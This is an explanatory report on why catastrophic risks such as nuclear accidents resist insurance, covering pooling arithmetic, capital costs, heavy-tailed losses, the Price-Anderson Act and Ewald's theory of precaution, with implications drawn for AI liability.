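# The limits of insurability for catastrophic risk and what they imply for AI

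## What makes a risk insurable

In insurance, many people each pay a small, certain sum so that the few who suffer a loss can recover from it. A risk is insurable when an insurer can cover the loss at a price that buyers will pay and that keeps the insurer solvent. Most house fires, car accidents and early deaths meet this condition, but some catastrophes have not. Insurers would not carry the full risk of nuclear power in the 1950s, reduced terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, resisted claims for the business closures of 2020, and since 2023 have begun to exclude artificial intelligence (AI) from some policies. Each time, states have had to decide whether to limit what the responsible party owes, share the loss with insurers, pay victims directly or control the dangerous activity.

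The same decision arises for an AI catastrophe, meaning harm caused through AI that is large enough to strain a national insurance market, up to and including human extinction. Whether insurers could ever cover one depends on why they refuse any risk, and much of the reason is arithmetic.

### Pooling and correlation

The economist Frank Knight illustrated the principle with champagne making in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). A producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the producer can treat breakage as a fixed cost, like labour, and include it in the price. An insurer that covers thousands of houses can treat fire losses the same way, but the owner of a single house cannot.

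An insurer that sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, can expect to pay $100 million a year, or $10,000 a policy. If the losses are independent, meaning that one policyholder's loss doesn't make another's more likely, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about $10 million. The total will fall between $70 million and $130 million in nearly every year, so the insurer can plan for it.

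Now suppose the policies share some causes, so that any two of them have a small correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means all or none. When one policyholder suffers a loss, the chance that any other given policyholder suffers one in the same year is then about 6% instead of 1%. The standard deviation of the total rises to about $223 million, more than twice the expected loss. In the extreme case where all 10,000 policies depend on one common cause, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one.

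A short formula covers all these cases. For N policies, each with variance σ² (the standard deviation squared) and with correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the average loss per policy is

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

which is the same as σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ². The part divided by N shrinks towards zero as the insurer sells more policies. The remainder, ρσ², has no N in it, and no amount of growth removes it. With independent losses, an insurer that grows from 100 policies to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation per policy from about $9,950 to $995. With a correlation of 0.05, the same growth takes it from about $24,300 to $22,300, and there it more or less stops. With one common cause, an insurer of 10,000 policies is no safer, relative to its size, than an insurer of one. Correlated losses, in short, are losses that strike many policyholders at once from one cause, so that pooling them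 gives little protection.

### What capital does to the price

An insurer has to be able to pay claims in a bad year as well as an average one, so it holds capital, which is money from investors that backs the policies. Investors want a return for putting that money at risk, and the insurer includes this return in the premium, the price of the policy. Suppose investors ask for 10% a year on top of what the money earns in safe investments.

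In the independent case, $30 million of capital above the expected loss is enough to pay claims in all but perhaps one year in several hundred. That capital costs $3 million a year, so the insurer needs premiums of $103 million plus its running expenses. In the common-cause case, the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion. Policyholders contribute $100 million for expected losses, so investors must put up the other $9.9 billion, for which they want $990 million a year. The cover then costs about $1.09 billion a year, against $100 million of expected loss. Each policyholder would pay $109,000 a year to insure $1 million, and within ten years would have paid more than a claim could return. If the insurer could also use the capital charge to pay claims, the total annual cost would fall slightly, to $1 billion.

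An insurer could charge less by holding less capital. But with $1 billion behind the policies, it could pay only about a tenth of each claim when the event came, and buyers who know their claims will all arrive together have reason to consider this before they buy. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) models this problem and finds that demand can rise with the price when prices are low, and that the absence of an insurance market can be a stable outcome.

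Insurers reduce the capital charge by drawing on money that the same event does not threaten. They do this mainly by buying reinsurance, which covers part of their own losses. A company exposed to Californian earthquakes and one exposed to Florida hurricanes can each take some of the other's risk, or both can pass it to a reinsurer abroad, so that the same capital backs disasters that rarely coincide. Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the industry. The investors earn interest, but if a defined disaster happens, they lose their money and it goes toward the losses. Because the same capital can back several risks, real catastrophe cover usually costs less than the common-cause example implies. The cost falls less when one cause strikes everywhere at once, because it would also hit the reinsurer's other policies and the investors' other holdings.

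Capital is expensive even for storms and earthquakes, and the price of cover depends on more than the probability of a disaster. *The market for catastrophe risk*, a study of cover for natural hazards, found that most insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, where theory suggests that protection is worth most, and that premiums were high relative to expected losses. Of eight explanations, it favoured restrictions on the supply of capital. The economists Lakdawalla and Zanjani found it puzzling that the price of passing on catastrophe risk seemed so high and that insurers did not share the risk evenly. In *The Shape of Uncertainty*, Keykhah (2000) used fieldwork to study how underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept, worked at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and concluded that available capital and business relationships drove catastrophe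 reinsurance there.

### Heavy tails

The formula above assumes that losses have a finite variance. Some distributions have tails so heavy, meaning that extreme losses are so frequent, that this assumption fails. A common way to describe them is a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^−α. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. With α = 1, doubling x only halves the chance of a loss larger than x.

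When α is above 2, ordinary pooling works. Between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and pooling works slowly. For the standard distributions of this type with α = 1.5, combining 10,000 independent losses narrows the spread of the average by a factor of about 22, compared with 100 for losses with finite variance. At α = 1, the average of 10,000 losses is as widely spread as a single loss. Below 1, the average is riskier than a single loss, and the expected loss is also infinite, so an insurer cannot base a premium on it. These limits apply even when losses are independent, because one loss can be so large that it exceeds the premiums from everything else in the pool, and taking on more risks mainly gives the insurer more chances of such a loss.

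Pooling may fail for catastrophic risks even though actual losses are finite and an insurer cannot lose more than it owns. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, shows this in a model of insurers with limited liability that face heavy-tailed losses. These insurers may choose to offer no catastrophe cover and to stay out of reinsurance, even though the market as a whole has enough capacity to share the risk fully. Spreading a few such risks among a few firms can leave each firm worse off, while spreading many risks among many firms would leave them better off. No firm starts sharing risk because it would be worse off unless many others did the same.

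Insurers sometimes have enough money between them to cover a risk but no way to commit it together. Ibragimov and colleagues call this a nondiversification trap and suggest that a central agency might have a role in coordinating insurers. The absence of insurance for a risk is therefore weak evidence that the loss is too big for private capital.

### Risk and uncertainty

Every calculation so far assumed that the 1% was known. Knight is the usual authority on cases where it isn't. Knight used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations where they don't, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to a group. A gambler can calculate the odds of a die from its shape, and an actuary can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of other houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge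 a factory can do neither, because the decision has too few parallels. Any probability the manufacturer assigns is an estimate that isn't based on a valid group of similar cases.

Knight saw many gradations between risk and uncertainty, although later writers often reduce his distinction to a rule that insurers can cover the first but not the second. He noted that Lloyd's had insured businesses against a royal coronation not taking place on schedule, and had guaranteed the weather in places with no records, on what he called "almost pure guesswork". Where the guesses were cautious and competent, the premiums covered the losses, because mistakes on one venture offset mistakes on another. Knight thought the truly uninsurable risks came mostly from a business owner's own decisions, partly because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

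Missing data alone may not make a risk uninsurable, because an insurer can offset its errors across policies. Lloyd's could misjudge the risk to a coronation and recover the loss on cargo and weather policies. But this requires many unrelated policies, each small enough that the insurer can survive a loss on it. An insurer that loses all its capital in one catastrophe can't write later policies to recover the loss.

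Baruch Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, asked in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984) whether uncertainty is ever objective. He gave no general answer but offered a parallel from mathematics, in which one idealised computer can produce a sequence of numbers whose origin no simpler computer can work out. Similarly, an event may look like pure chance to the insurer but quite predictable to somebody who knows more, possibly the customer.

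### Berliner's nine criteria

Two years earlier, Berliner had published the checklist that the industry still uses, in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) sorts the checklist's nine criteria into three groups. The table lists them, using Berliner's original versions of loss frequency and premium, which Biener and Eling had adapted to insurance for poor households.

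| Group | Criterion | Condition for insurability |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses are independent of one another and predictable |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst single event |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | High enough to estimate from experience |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive |
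| Market | Premium | Gives a sufficient return on capital, and buyers can afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | Buyers accept the ceiling on what the policy pays |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover fits society's values and does not encourage crime |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover |

Information asymmetry means that the customer knows things the insurer doesn't. Besides moral hazard, it produces adverse selection. The people most likely to suffer a loss are the most eager to buy insurance, which raises the premium. The higher premium drives away safer customers, which raises it again.

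The premium criterion connects the list to the arithmetic of pooling. Biener and Eling divide a sound premium into the expected loss, a loading for ordinary fluctuation, a further loading for the chance that the insurer has the probabilities wrong, and expenses. An insurer that is unsure of the probabilities can therefore still offer cover, but it charges more as its uncertainty grows, until the premium is more than the buyer will pay.

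Applying the nine criteria takes judgment. *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* notes that they are not all independent, and that insurability depends on the market as well as the actuary's figures. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, applied the criteria to generative AI and acknowledged that such ratings are subjective. Which criterion matters most also depends on the type of insurance. Of the 131 articles on insurance for the poor that Biener and Eling reviewed, 41% raised problems of information asymmetry and 38% problems with the premium, but only 5% raised the maximum possible loss. Small policies for poor households seldom threaten to ruin an insurer in one day, whereas that is the main concern with a catastrophe.

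### Three limits

For catastrophes, the checklist gives insurers a few reasons to refuse a risk. A risk meets the pricing limit when nobody can estimate its likelihood or size well enough to agree on a premium. Unpredictable losses, rare losses and hidden information all cause this problem. A risk meets the capacity limit when the possible loss exceeds the capital that insurers will commit to it. The criteria on maximum loss, average loss, cover limits and independence of losses guard against this.

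Uncertainty about the probability of a loss is a different problem from correlation between losses, though people often confuse them. In the worked example, suppose that insurers cannot tell whether the yearly chance of loss is 0.1% or 5%. If the 10,000 losses are independent, the expected cost is anywhere from $10 million to $500 million, and insurers and buyers are unlikely to agree on a price. If all the losses have one common cause, the cost including capital is about $1.01 billion to $1.45 billion. The fiftyfold difference in probability then raises the price by less than half, because most of the premium pays for capital that the insurer must hold whatever the probability. For a large enough correlated loss, better forecasts would not make the cover much cheaper.

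Berliner's nine criteria leave out the remaining reason a risk can be uninsurable, the compensation limit. A risk meets this limit when money paid afterwards could not repair the harm, or when nobody would be left to pay or receive it. All nine criteria count the loss in money and rely on there being an insurer to pay and a claimant to be paid. The Swiss Insurance Association's *You can't insure everything* gives the example of a burglary, after which the insurer can reimburse the price of family heirlooms but cannot restore the memory of parents and grandparents that went with them. Knight made the same point about death, observing that life insurance, so far as it is insurance at all, covers the premature loss of earning power.

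The compensation limit is a matter of degree. People insure heirloom jewellery and lives because the payment helps, so even partial compensation can support a market. A policy becomes useless only in extreme cases, where the harm destroys both the claimants and the insurers. Experience and better models can ease the pricing limit, and more capital or a state guarantee can ease the capacity limit. None of these eases the compensation limit, so the only option there is to prevent the harm.

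### Losses that insurers leave behind

An insurer that does not want to cover a risk usually writes an exclusion, a clause that removes a named cause of loss from the policy and leaves the rest of the coverage in place. Whoever suffers an excluded loss bears it, unless a court makes the responsible party pay.

Lawyers and economists call a person or company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the damage it could cause, and so is not deterred by the part it cannot pay. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs an activity with a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A safety measure that removed the danger for $50 million a year would prevent twice its cost in expected harm, but it would save the firm only $10 million. Full insurance would seem a waste of money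 to the firm for the same reason.

States can change who pays for catastrophic losses. A liability cap is a legal limit on what a responsible party can be made to pay for an accident. It makes the remaining exposure easier to insure, but leaves losses above the cap to the victims or the public. A backstop is a government promise to cover losses above what private insurers bear. In the common-cause example, the state would not need to hold $9.9 billion in reserve, because it can tax and borrow after a disaster. But taxpayers would then bear the risk that investors wanted $990 million a year to bear. If the state charges nothing for the backstop, the insured firms also have less reason to be careful.

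Such choices are a form of government in the broad sense used by the French philosopher Michel Foucault and his followers, who apply the word to any organised direction of how people act, whether by states, insurers or others. Insurers have long governed in this way. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, recounts that the association's model codes have no legal force until American states and cities adopt them. They almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. An insurer that excludes a risk gives up this influence along with the premium, leaving others to make the activity safer, if anyone does.

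## Nuclear power from 1957: liability caps and shared cover

American insurers had to decide what to do about nuclear power before any private company ran a reactor. Until 1954 the federal government owned every reactor and bore its own losses. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened nuclear power to private firms, whose neighbours could sue them. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) traces the insurance problem to testimony that Francis McCune of General Electric gave Congress while it was drafting the Act. McCune warned that the damage from one accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company, and proposed that the government make some provision for losses above what private insurers would cover. Because Congress had little research on the question and no private reactor was close to completion, it took no action.

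### Why insurers refused full cover

In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power, gave ten insurance executives access to its records and facilities. They reported in June that a catastrophe, though unlikely, could be more serious than anything then known in industry. They worried most about third-party liability, meaning claims for injury and property damage beyond the plant's boundary. They thought reactors would become insurable only if the AEC kept strict safety standards and an expert committee to review reactor hazards.

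In 1959, Butler described the insurers' position in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*. Before reactors, a $5 million liability policy was large, and the world market would probably have offered no more than $20 million for any single risk, but the nuclear companies were asking for $50 million to $100 million. Radiation can also cause leukaemia that appears years after exposure and genetic damage that appears in a later generation, so an insurer could not tell when it had seen the last claim from an accident.

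Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how bad a reactor accident could be. The AEC answered in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740, prepared mostly by staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory. WASH-740 estimated that the complete meltdown of a large reactor could cause anywhere from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, and from $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage. Some experts thought the likelihood too uncertain to express as a number. Others shared that doubt but still gave estimates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

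With those figures, reactors ran into both the pricing limit and the capacity limit, and capacity was the tighter constraint. A $7 billion loss has an expected cost of $70,000 a year at the highest of the probabilities and $7 a year at the lowest. Even if everyone had agreed on the highest, insurers could not have offered full cover, because $7 billion was more than 100 times what they eventually raised. At the 10% return assumed in the previous section, investors would have wanted $700 million a year for putting up that much capital, and only a handful of reactors would have shared the bill.

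It is harder to establish whether the industry needed full cover, because most of the evidence comes from companies that stood to gain from federal help. The president of Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, told Congress in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not slow its reactor project. A year later, at a closed seminar, he said the company would build the reactor but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. A panel that advised the Joint Committee concluded in January 1956 that two or three years remained before a lack of insurance could delay anything, and called a federal insurance programme a threat to private enterprise. Representative Chet Holifield complained that companies which had campaigned for private nuclear power were now "putting their big toe in the water".

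### The Act of 1957

Insurers increased their capacity by pooling it. According to Butler, 141 shareholder-owned companies formed one liability pool that offered $46.5 million per reactor site, and 105 mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, formed another that offered $13.5 million. Together the pools offered $60 million, about 30% of it from reinsurers. Members had to insure every nuclear facility through the pools. Earlier pools had let members choose which risks to send, and had lost money on the ones members didn't want to keep.

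The insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary liability policies. This helped make the $60 million possible, because a reinsurer that might face claims from the same accident under dozens of other contracts would have committed less to the pools, or nothing. All American property and liability policies still exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a reactor cannot claim on its home insurance for contamination and depends on the special scheme that Congress created.

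Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The operator of a large reactor had to buy all the private liability cover available, which was $60 million, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million of claims. The Act capped everyone's combined liability at the sum of the two, $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. The protection extended to designers, builders, suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, such as the owner of an aircraft that crashed into the reactor.

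The $500 million figure had little to do with the damage a reactor could cause. Mazuzan and Walker found that James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested it as the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson accepted it because he doubted that Congress would sign what he called a blank cheque. The AEC's staff had preferred an unlimited indemnity, arguing that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might not fully compensate victims. The $560 million cap was 8% of the highest property damage estimate in WASH-740.

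The AEC's staff wanted to charge operators only a nominal $100 for administering the federal indemnity, since nobody could calculate a proper premium. The Bureau of the Budget replied that the protection had a monetary value and that giving it away would be a subsidy. The statute still sets an annual fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, which is $90,000 a year for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, before any reduction for higher private cover.

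### From federal money to shared assessments

In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal layer with money from the industry. It required reactor owners to promise payments after an accident at any plant in the country. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence, private insurance and these promises together exceeded the original $560 million. Federal indemnity for large operating reactors had by then effectively ended, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

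The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. Each reactor site carries $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, the successor to the 1950s pools. If claims exceed that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors owe equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. If claims threaten to exhaust both layers, the owners may also owe a surcharge of up to 5%. Including the surcharge, the total is about $16.3 billion per accident, which is also the cap on liability.

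Owners pay their shares in instalments. The limit in 2026 is $24.714 million per reactor per year for any one accident (Code of Federal Regulations, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, 2026). An accident that caused $5 billion of damage to the public would draw on the layers as follows.

| Source of money | Cost per reactor | Total |
|---|---|---|
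| Insurance on the damaged site | – | $500 million |
| All 95 reactors, first year | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion |
| All 95 reactors, second year | $22.7 million | $2.15 billion |
| Total | $47.4 million | $5 billion |

If victims needed the whole sum in the first year, the NRC could ask Congress to advance the money, or borrow it from the Treasury with Congress's approval, and repay it with interest from the second instalment. If a larger accident required the full $158 million, owners would need until the seventh year to pay it.

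These assessments avoid much of the capital charge that makes catastrophe cover expensive. If investors had to set aside $15 billion and wanted a 10% annual return, this would cost $1.5 billion a year, or nearly $16 million per reactor. Under the Act, owners pay the assessments only after an accident. Until then, they only have to show that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or accounts that prove they have enough cash flow. Their insurance premiums averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025.

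However, this money depends on the industry's finances just after an accident, when they may be weakest. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the companies they examined could afford $20 million to $50 million per reactor in a year, and that some would struggle to pay more. If an owner fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property. A serious accident might also lead regulators to close similar reactors, which would cut the income of the companies that owe the assessments. Each reactor that leaves the scheme removes $158 million from it, and the number operating in the United States fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

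Private insurers have contributed much less to the growth in cover. The executives who studied the risk in 1955 expected insurers to offer more as they learned about reactors, and in cash terms they did. But Arceneaux and colleagues put the original $60 million at $546 million in 2019 prices, more than the $450 million available when they wrote or the $500 million available now. Insurers' real commitment to a single site has not grown in more than sixty years, although no American accident in that time exceeded the private layer. Insurers still say they cannot calculate the risk from loss records and have to rely on judgment.

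Supporters had presented the government's role as temporary, lasting until ordinary insurance could take over. One executive told Congress in the 1950s that the government should help until experience had reduced the risks to "reasonable commercial dimensions". Congress has since extended the Act repeatedly. The draft by Arceneaux and colleagues recommended a ten-year extension so that lawmakers could reconsider the scheme as old plants closed and new designs appeared. In 2024 Congress extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065. Reactors that receive their protection before then keep it for as long as they operate.

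### What the law promises above the cap

The government no longer indemnifies the large reactors that supply nearly all of the country's nuclear electricity for losses beyond what the industry pays, though people often describe the scheme as if it did. For example, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes a similar scheme for AI, cites nuclear power as a case of government indemnification for losses that are strictly uninsurable. That description was true of all large reactors in 1957. It is still true of some smaller reactors and of contractors at Department of Energy sites, whom the government indemnifies for up to $16.6 billion per accident.

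Under the Price-Anderson Act, codified in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, if damage exceeds the liability cap, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it determines necessary to provide full and prompt compensation. Within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the cap, the president must send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for raising the money and at least one compensation plan. The Senate then considers any plan under rules that limit delay. Congress may tax reactor owners to fund the compensation.

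This provision commits Congress to a procedure and an aim. Congress has set aside no money for it, and a later Congress could approve less than full compensation or fail to agree on a plan. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the provision as neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, likewise says that payment above the cap would require congressional approval and that the source of the funds is undecided. In this report's terms, the law for large reactors combines a liability cap with a possible backstop.

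Victims would meanwhile have to share the money available under the cap. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, insurers and owners can pay out no more than 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court then decides how to divide the rest among claims for injuries, property damage and illnesses that may appear years later.

The Supreme Court upheld the liability cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the leading case on the Act according to OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*. People who lived near reactors that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina had argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process, since it could leave them without full compensation, and a lower court had agreed. The Supreme Court found the cap a rational way to bring private companies into nuclear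 power. It also found that the Act gave victims a reasonable substitute for their ordinary right to sue, because it assured them of a fund, spared them from having to prove fault after a serious accident and committed Congress to act if the fund ran out, although that commitment had no fixed sum attached.

The plaintiffs could bring the case only because the courts accepted that Duke would probably not have finished the plants without the Act. That finding supports the industry's account of why it needed a cap. It also means that the cap increased the number of reactors and therefore the public's exposure to accidents.

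### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The largest American test of the scheme came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Private insurers had $140 million available. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters were ready with money for their living expenses. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims came to $42 million and legal and other expenses to $29 million, for a total of about $71 million.

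The pools paid quickly after Three Mile Island, which is one of the main arguments for the Act. But the accident used only about half of the private layer, and no accident has yet reached the industry assessments, so nobody knows how well owners would pay them. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times as much as the public claims. Liability insurance didn't cover the cleanup, and the NRC afterwards required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for stabilisation and decontamination.

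Japan's 1961 law instead made reactor operators liable without fault and without limit, but required them to hold financial security for only part of what they might owe. By 2019 the required security was about $1.1 billion. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, and three reactors released radioactive material. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues give a total above $200 billion, which appears to include the cleanup.

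The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, had unlimited liability but could not have paid the compensation it owed and stayed in business. That same year, the Japanese government created a public fund, financed it with government bonds and passed the money to the company to pay claims. Tokyo Electric and the other nuclear operators were to repay the fund over many years. The arrangement did not reduce what victims could legally claim.

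Tokyo Electric's liability was unlimited, but the company was judgment-proof for most of the loss, as almost any company would have been. Japanese victims had an uncapped claim on a company that needed rescue, whereas American victims of a comparable disaster would have had a capped claim on money that owners had already promised. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the cap for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, a little over half of the $90 billion, because the assessments would apply once for each reactor. In both countries the largest losses would fall to the state or go unpaid, and the laws differ mainly in how much the industry must pay first and whether the victim or the government has to ask for more.

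### How large the subsidy is

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares reactor owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Economists' estimates of its size vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) inferred the odds of large losses from the premiums insurers charged for the private layer, then extrapolated to losses above the cap. They estimated the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year under the rules before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the industry's obligations in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in the calculation and reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) put the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

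Apart from the error, the estimates are so sensitive because they depend on losses that have almost never happened. In a simple calculation, the expected subsidy is the yearly chance of a very severe accident multiplied by the damage above $16.3 billion. The damage could be $56.8 billion, the highest estimate that Arceneaux and colleagues found in reactor owners' own studies of severe accidents, or $200 billion, their figure for Fukushima. The chance could be one in a million per reactor per year, or one in 100,000, the pessimistic end of the range in 1957. Arceneaux and colleagues also report a 5% chance of core damage over ten years. If that refers to the whole American fleet, it is higher still, at about one in 19,000 per reactor per year, though most accidents that damage a core would cost the public far less than the worst case.

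| Yearly chance per reactor | Subsidy if damage is $56.8 billion | Subsidy if damage is $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $40,500 | $184,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $405,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 19,000 | $2.1 million | $9.7 million |

The highest result is about 240 times the lowest, and premiums for the first $500 million of damage can't show which is right. The smallest losses in the owners' studies of worst-case accidents, about $6 billion, would fall well within the cap and so involve no subsidy of this kind.

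All these figures measure the average cost to the public. A private insurer taking the cap's place would also charge for a return on capital. Investors who put up the $40.5 billion between the cap and a $56.8 billion accident would need about $4 billion a year to earn a 10% return. That is roughly $43 million a year for each of 95 reactors, however unlikely the accident. The price would fall if the same capital could also back other risks, but for rare accidents it would still be many times the expected loss. A government that counts average costs can therefore see the cap as almost free, even when a company that would otherwise have to buy the cover sees it as indispensable.

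### Insurers and reactor safety

Critics also argue that the cap makes owners less careful. In the $5 billion accident above, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same $47.4 million per reactor as owners on the other side of the country. If the damage exceeded $16.3 billion, it would pay nothing toward the excess. Owners therefore have much less financial reason to prevent the largest accidents than they would if each company had to pay for all the harm it caused.

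Trout replies that such a rule could not exist in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A cap set well above what the company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, makes more money available to cover the harm than unlimited liability alone. The American cap is well above what most single owners could pay, and Fukushima supports the point about solvency. Owners also stand to lose a great deal even if nobody sues them. Cleaning up Three Mile Island would have cost as much if no neighbour had made a claim.

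Evidence also suggests that insurers made reactors safer. The two pools of the 1950s already inspected sites jointly. American Nuclear Insurers regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their reports and recommendations with owners, according to Trout, who draws on John E. Gudgel's 2022 study of nuclear insurance. In most kinds of insurance, a company that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and one that makes strict demands may lose customers. Neither is much of a problem for a nuclear pool, because the law requires owners to buy its insurance and no one else sells it.

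The strongest example involves the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body run by plant owners that inspects reactors and circulates good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures damage to the plants, requires its members to join the institute. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, on which Trout relies, describes a utility whose managers ignored its warnings. The institute took the unusual step of sending those warnings to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Owners had good reason to support such pressure, because they might have to pay for one another's accidents and would all suffer if the public turned against nuclear power.

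This evidence comes from case studies, which cannot separate the effect of insurers from that of the NRC or of the industry's alarm after Three Mile Island. Nobody has compared similar reactors with and without insurers' inspections. The mutual covers damage to the plants, which the liability cap doesn't limit, so its success is little evidence of whether the cap is harmless. The liability pool can lose no more than $500 million on a site, so it has no direct stake in whether a disaster costs $5 billion or $50 billion. Its inspections help prevent the larger disaster to the extent that the same precautions prevent both. Trout presents insurers as a complement to public regulation. The insurance executives of 1955 also wanted federal safety review to remain a condition of licensing reactors, and they regarded it as a condition of their own business.

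## Ewald on precaution, 1986 to 2005

The Price-Anderson Act set how much money would be available to compensate victims of a reactor accident and who would provide it. It rested on the assumption that money was a suitable remedy, even for leukaemia and genetic damage. The French philosopher François Ewald, a former assistant to Michel Foucault, studied where that assumption came from and why it no longer fitted some harms by the 1990s. In his account, precaution becomes important when compensation is no longer an adequate response to the danger. Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is, or even that it exists.

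### Insurance as a way of governing

Ewald came to insurance by studying workplace accidents. In the Politique Internationale interview *The worry of uncertainty*, he recalled that mining disasters in the 1970s had led people to question rules that in effect tolerated such accidents. His study of those rules became *L'État providence* (1986), a history of the welfare state that treats insurance as a way of governing. By turning accidents into a regular cost that a group shares, insurance determines what employers, workers and citizens owe one another. In the essay *Insurance and Risk* (1991), Ewald claimed that nothing is a risk in itself but that anything can be one, depending on how people analyse the danger. A risk in this sense is calculable, belongs to a group, and concerns a sum of money rather than the injury itself. A danger that lacks the first property meets the pricing limit, one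 that lacks the second meets the capacity limit, and one that lacks the third meets the compensation limit.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in the same year as Ewald's history, arguing that industry was producing dangers of a new kind. According to *Le principe de précaution*, by Brunet, Delvenne and Joris, Beck held that these dangers cross borders and generations, that only experts can detect them, and that the damage is irreversible and more than insurance can repair. In that book and later essays, Beck treated private insurers' refusal to cover a danger as a practical sign that it had escaped modern society's control. This test is attractive because it relies on businesses with money at stake rather than on protesters, but it doesn't show why insurers refuse. American insurers declined to cover reactors in full mainly because they lacked capital, which is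 little evidence of whether engineers could control a reactor. Scholars later challenged Beck's claim with evidence from terrorism insurance.

### From fault to shared risk

Ewald set out his account of precaution in "Le retour du malin génie", a chapter of *Le principe de précaution dans la conduite des affaires humaines* (1997), edited by the economist Olivier Godard. Two English versions followed, *The Return of the Crafty Genius* (1999) and *The return of Descartes's malicious demon* (2002). The essay describes three paradigms, or general ways of dealing with insecurity.

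| Paradigm | Period | Central ideas | Who bears a misfortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Nineteenth century | Fault and foresight | The person it strikes, unless somebody else was at fault |
| Solidarity | Twentieth century | Risk and prevention | The group, through liability without fault and social insurance |
| Safety | From the 1980s | Uncertainty and precaution | No payment can fully make it good |

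In *Ｆ・エヴァルドの予防原則論*, the philosopher Kashiwaba (柏葉, 2005) reviewed the French essay section by section. Under responsibility, people could not shift their losses to others. Even a flood counted as the victim's failure to foresee it. The French Civil Code required anyone whose fault harmed another person to repair the damage, and Ewald reads this rule as a restriction, because victims had no claim unless someone else was at fault. Everyone therefore had a reason to be careful. But people could foresee many accidents they could not prevent, which is why private insurance spread during the same century.

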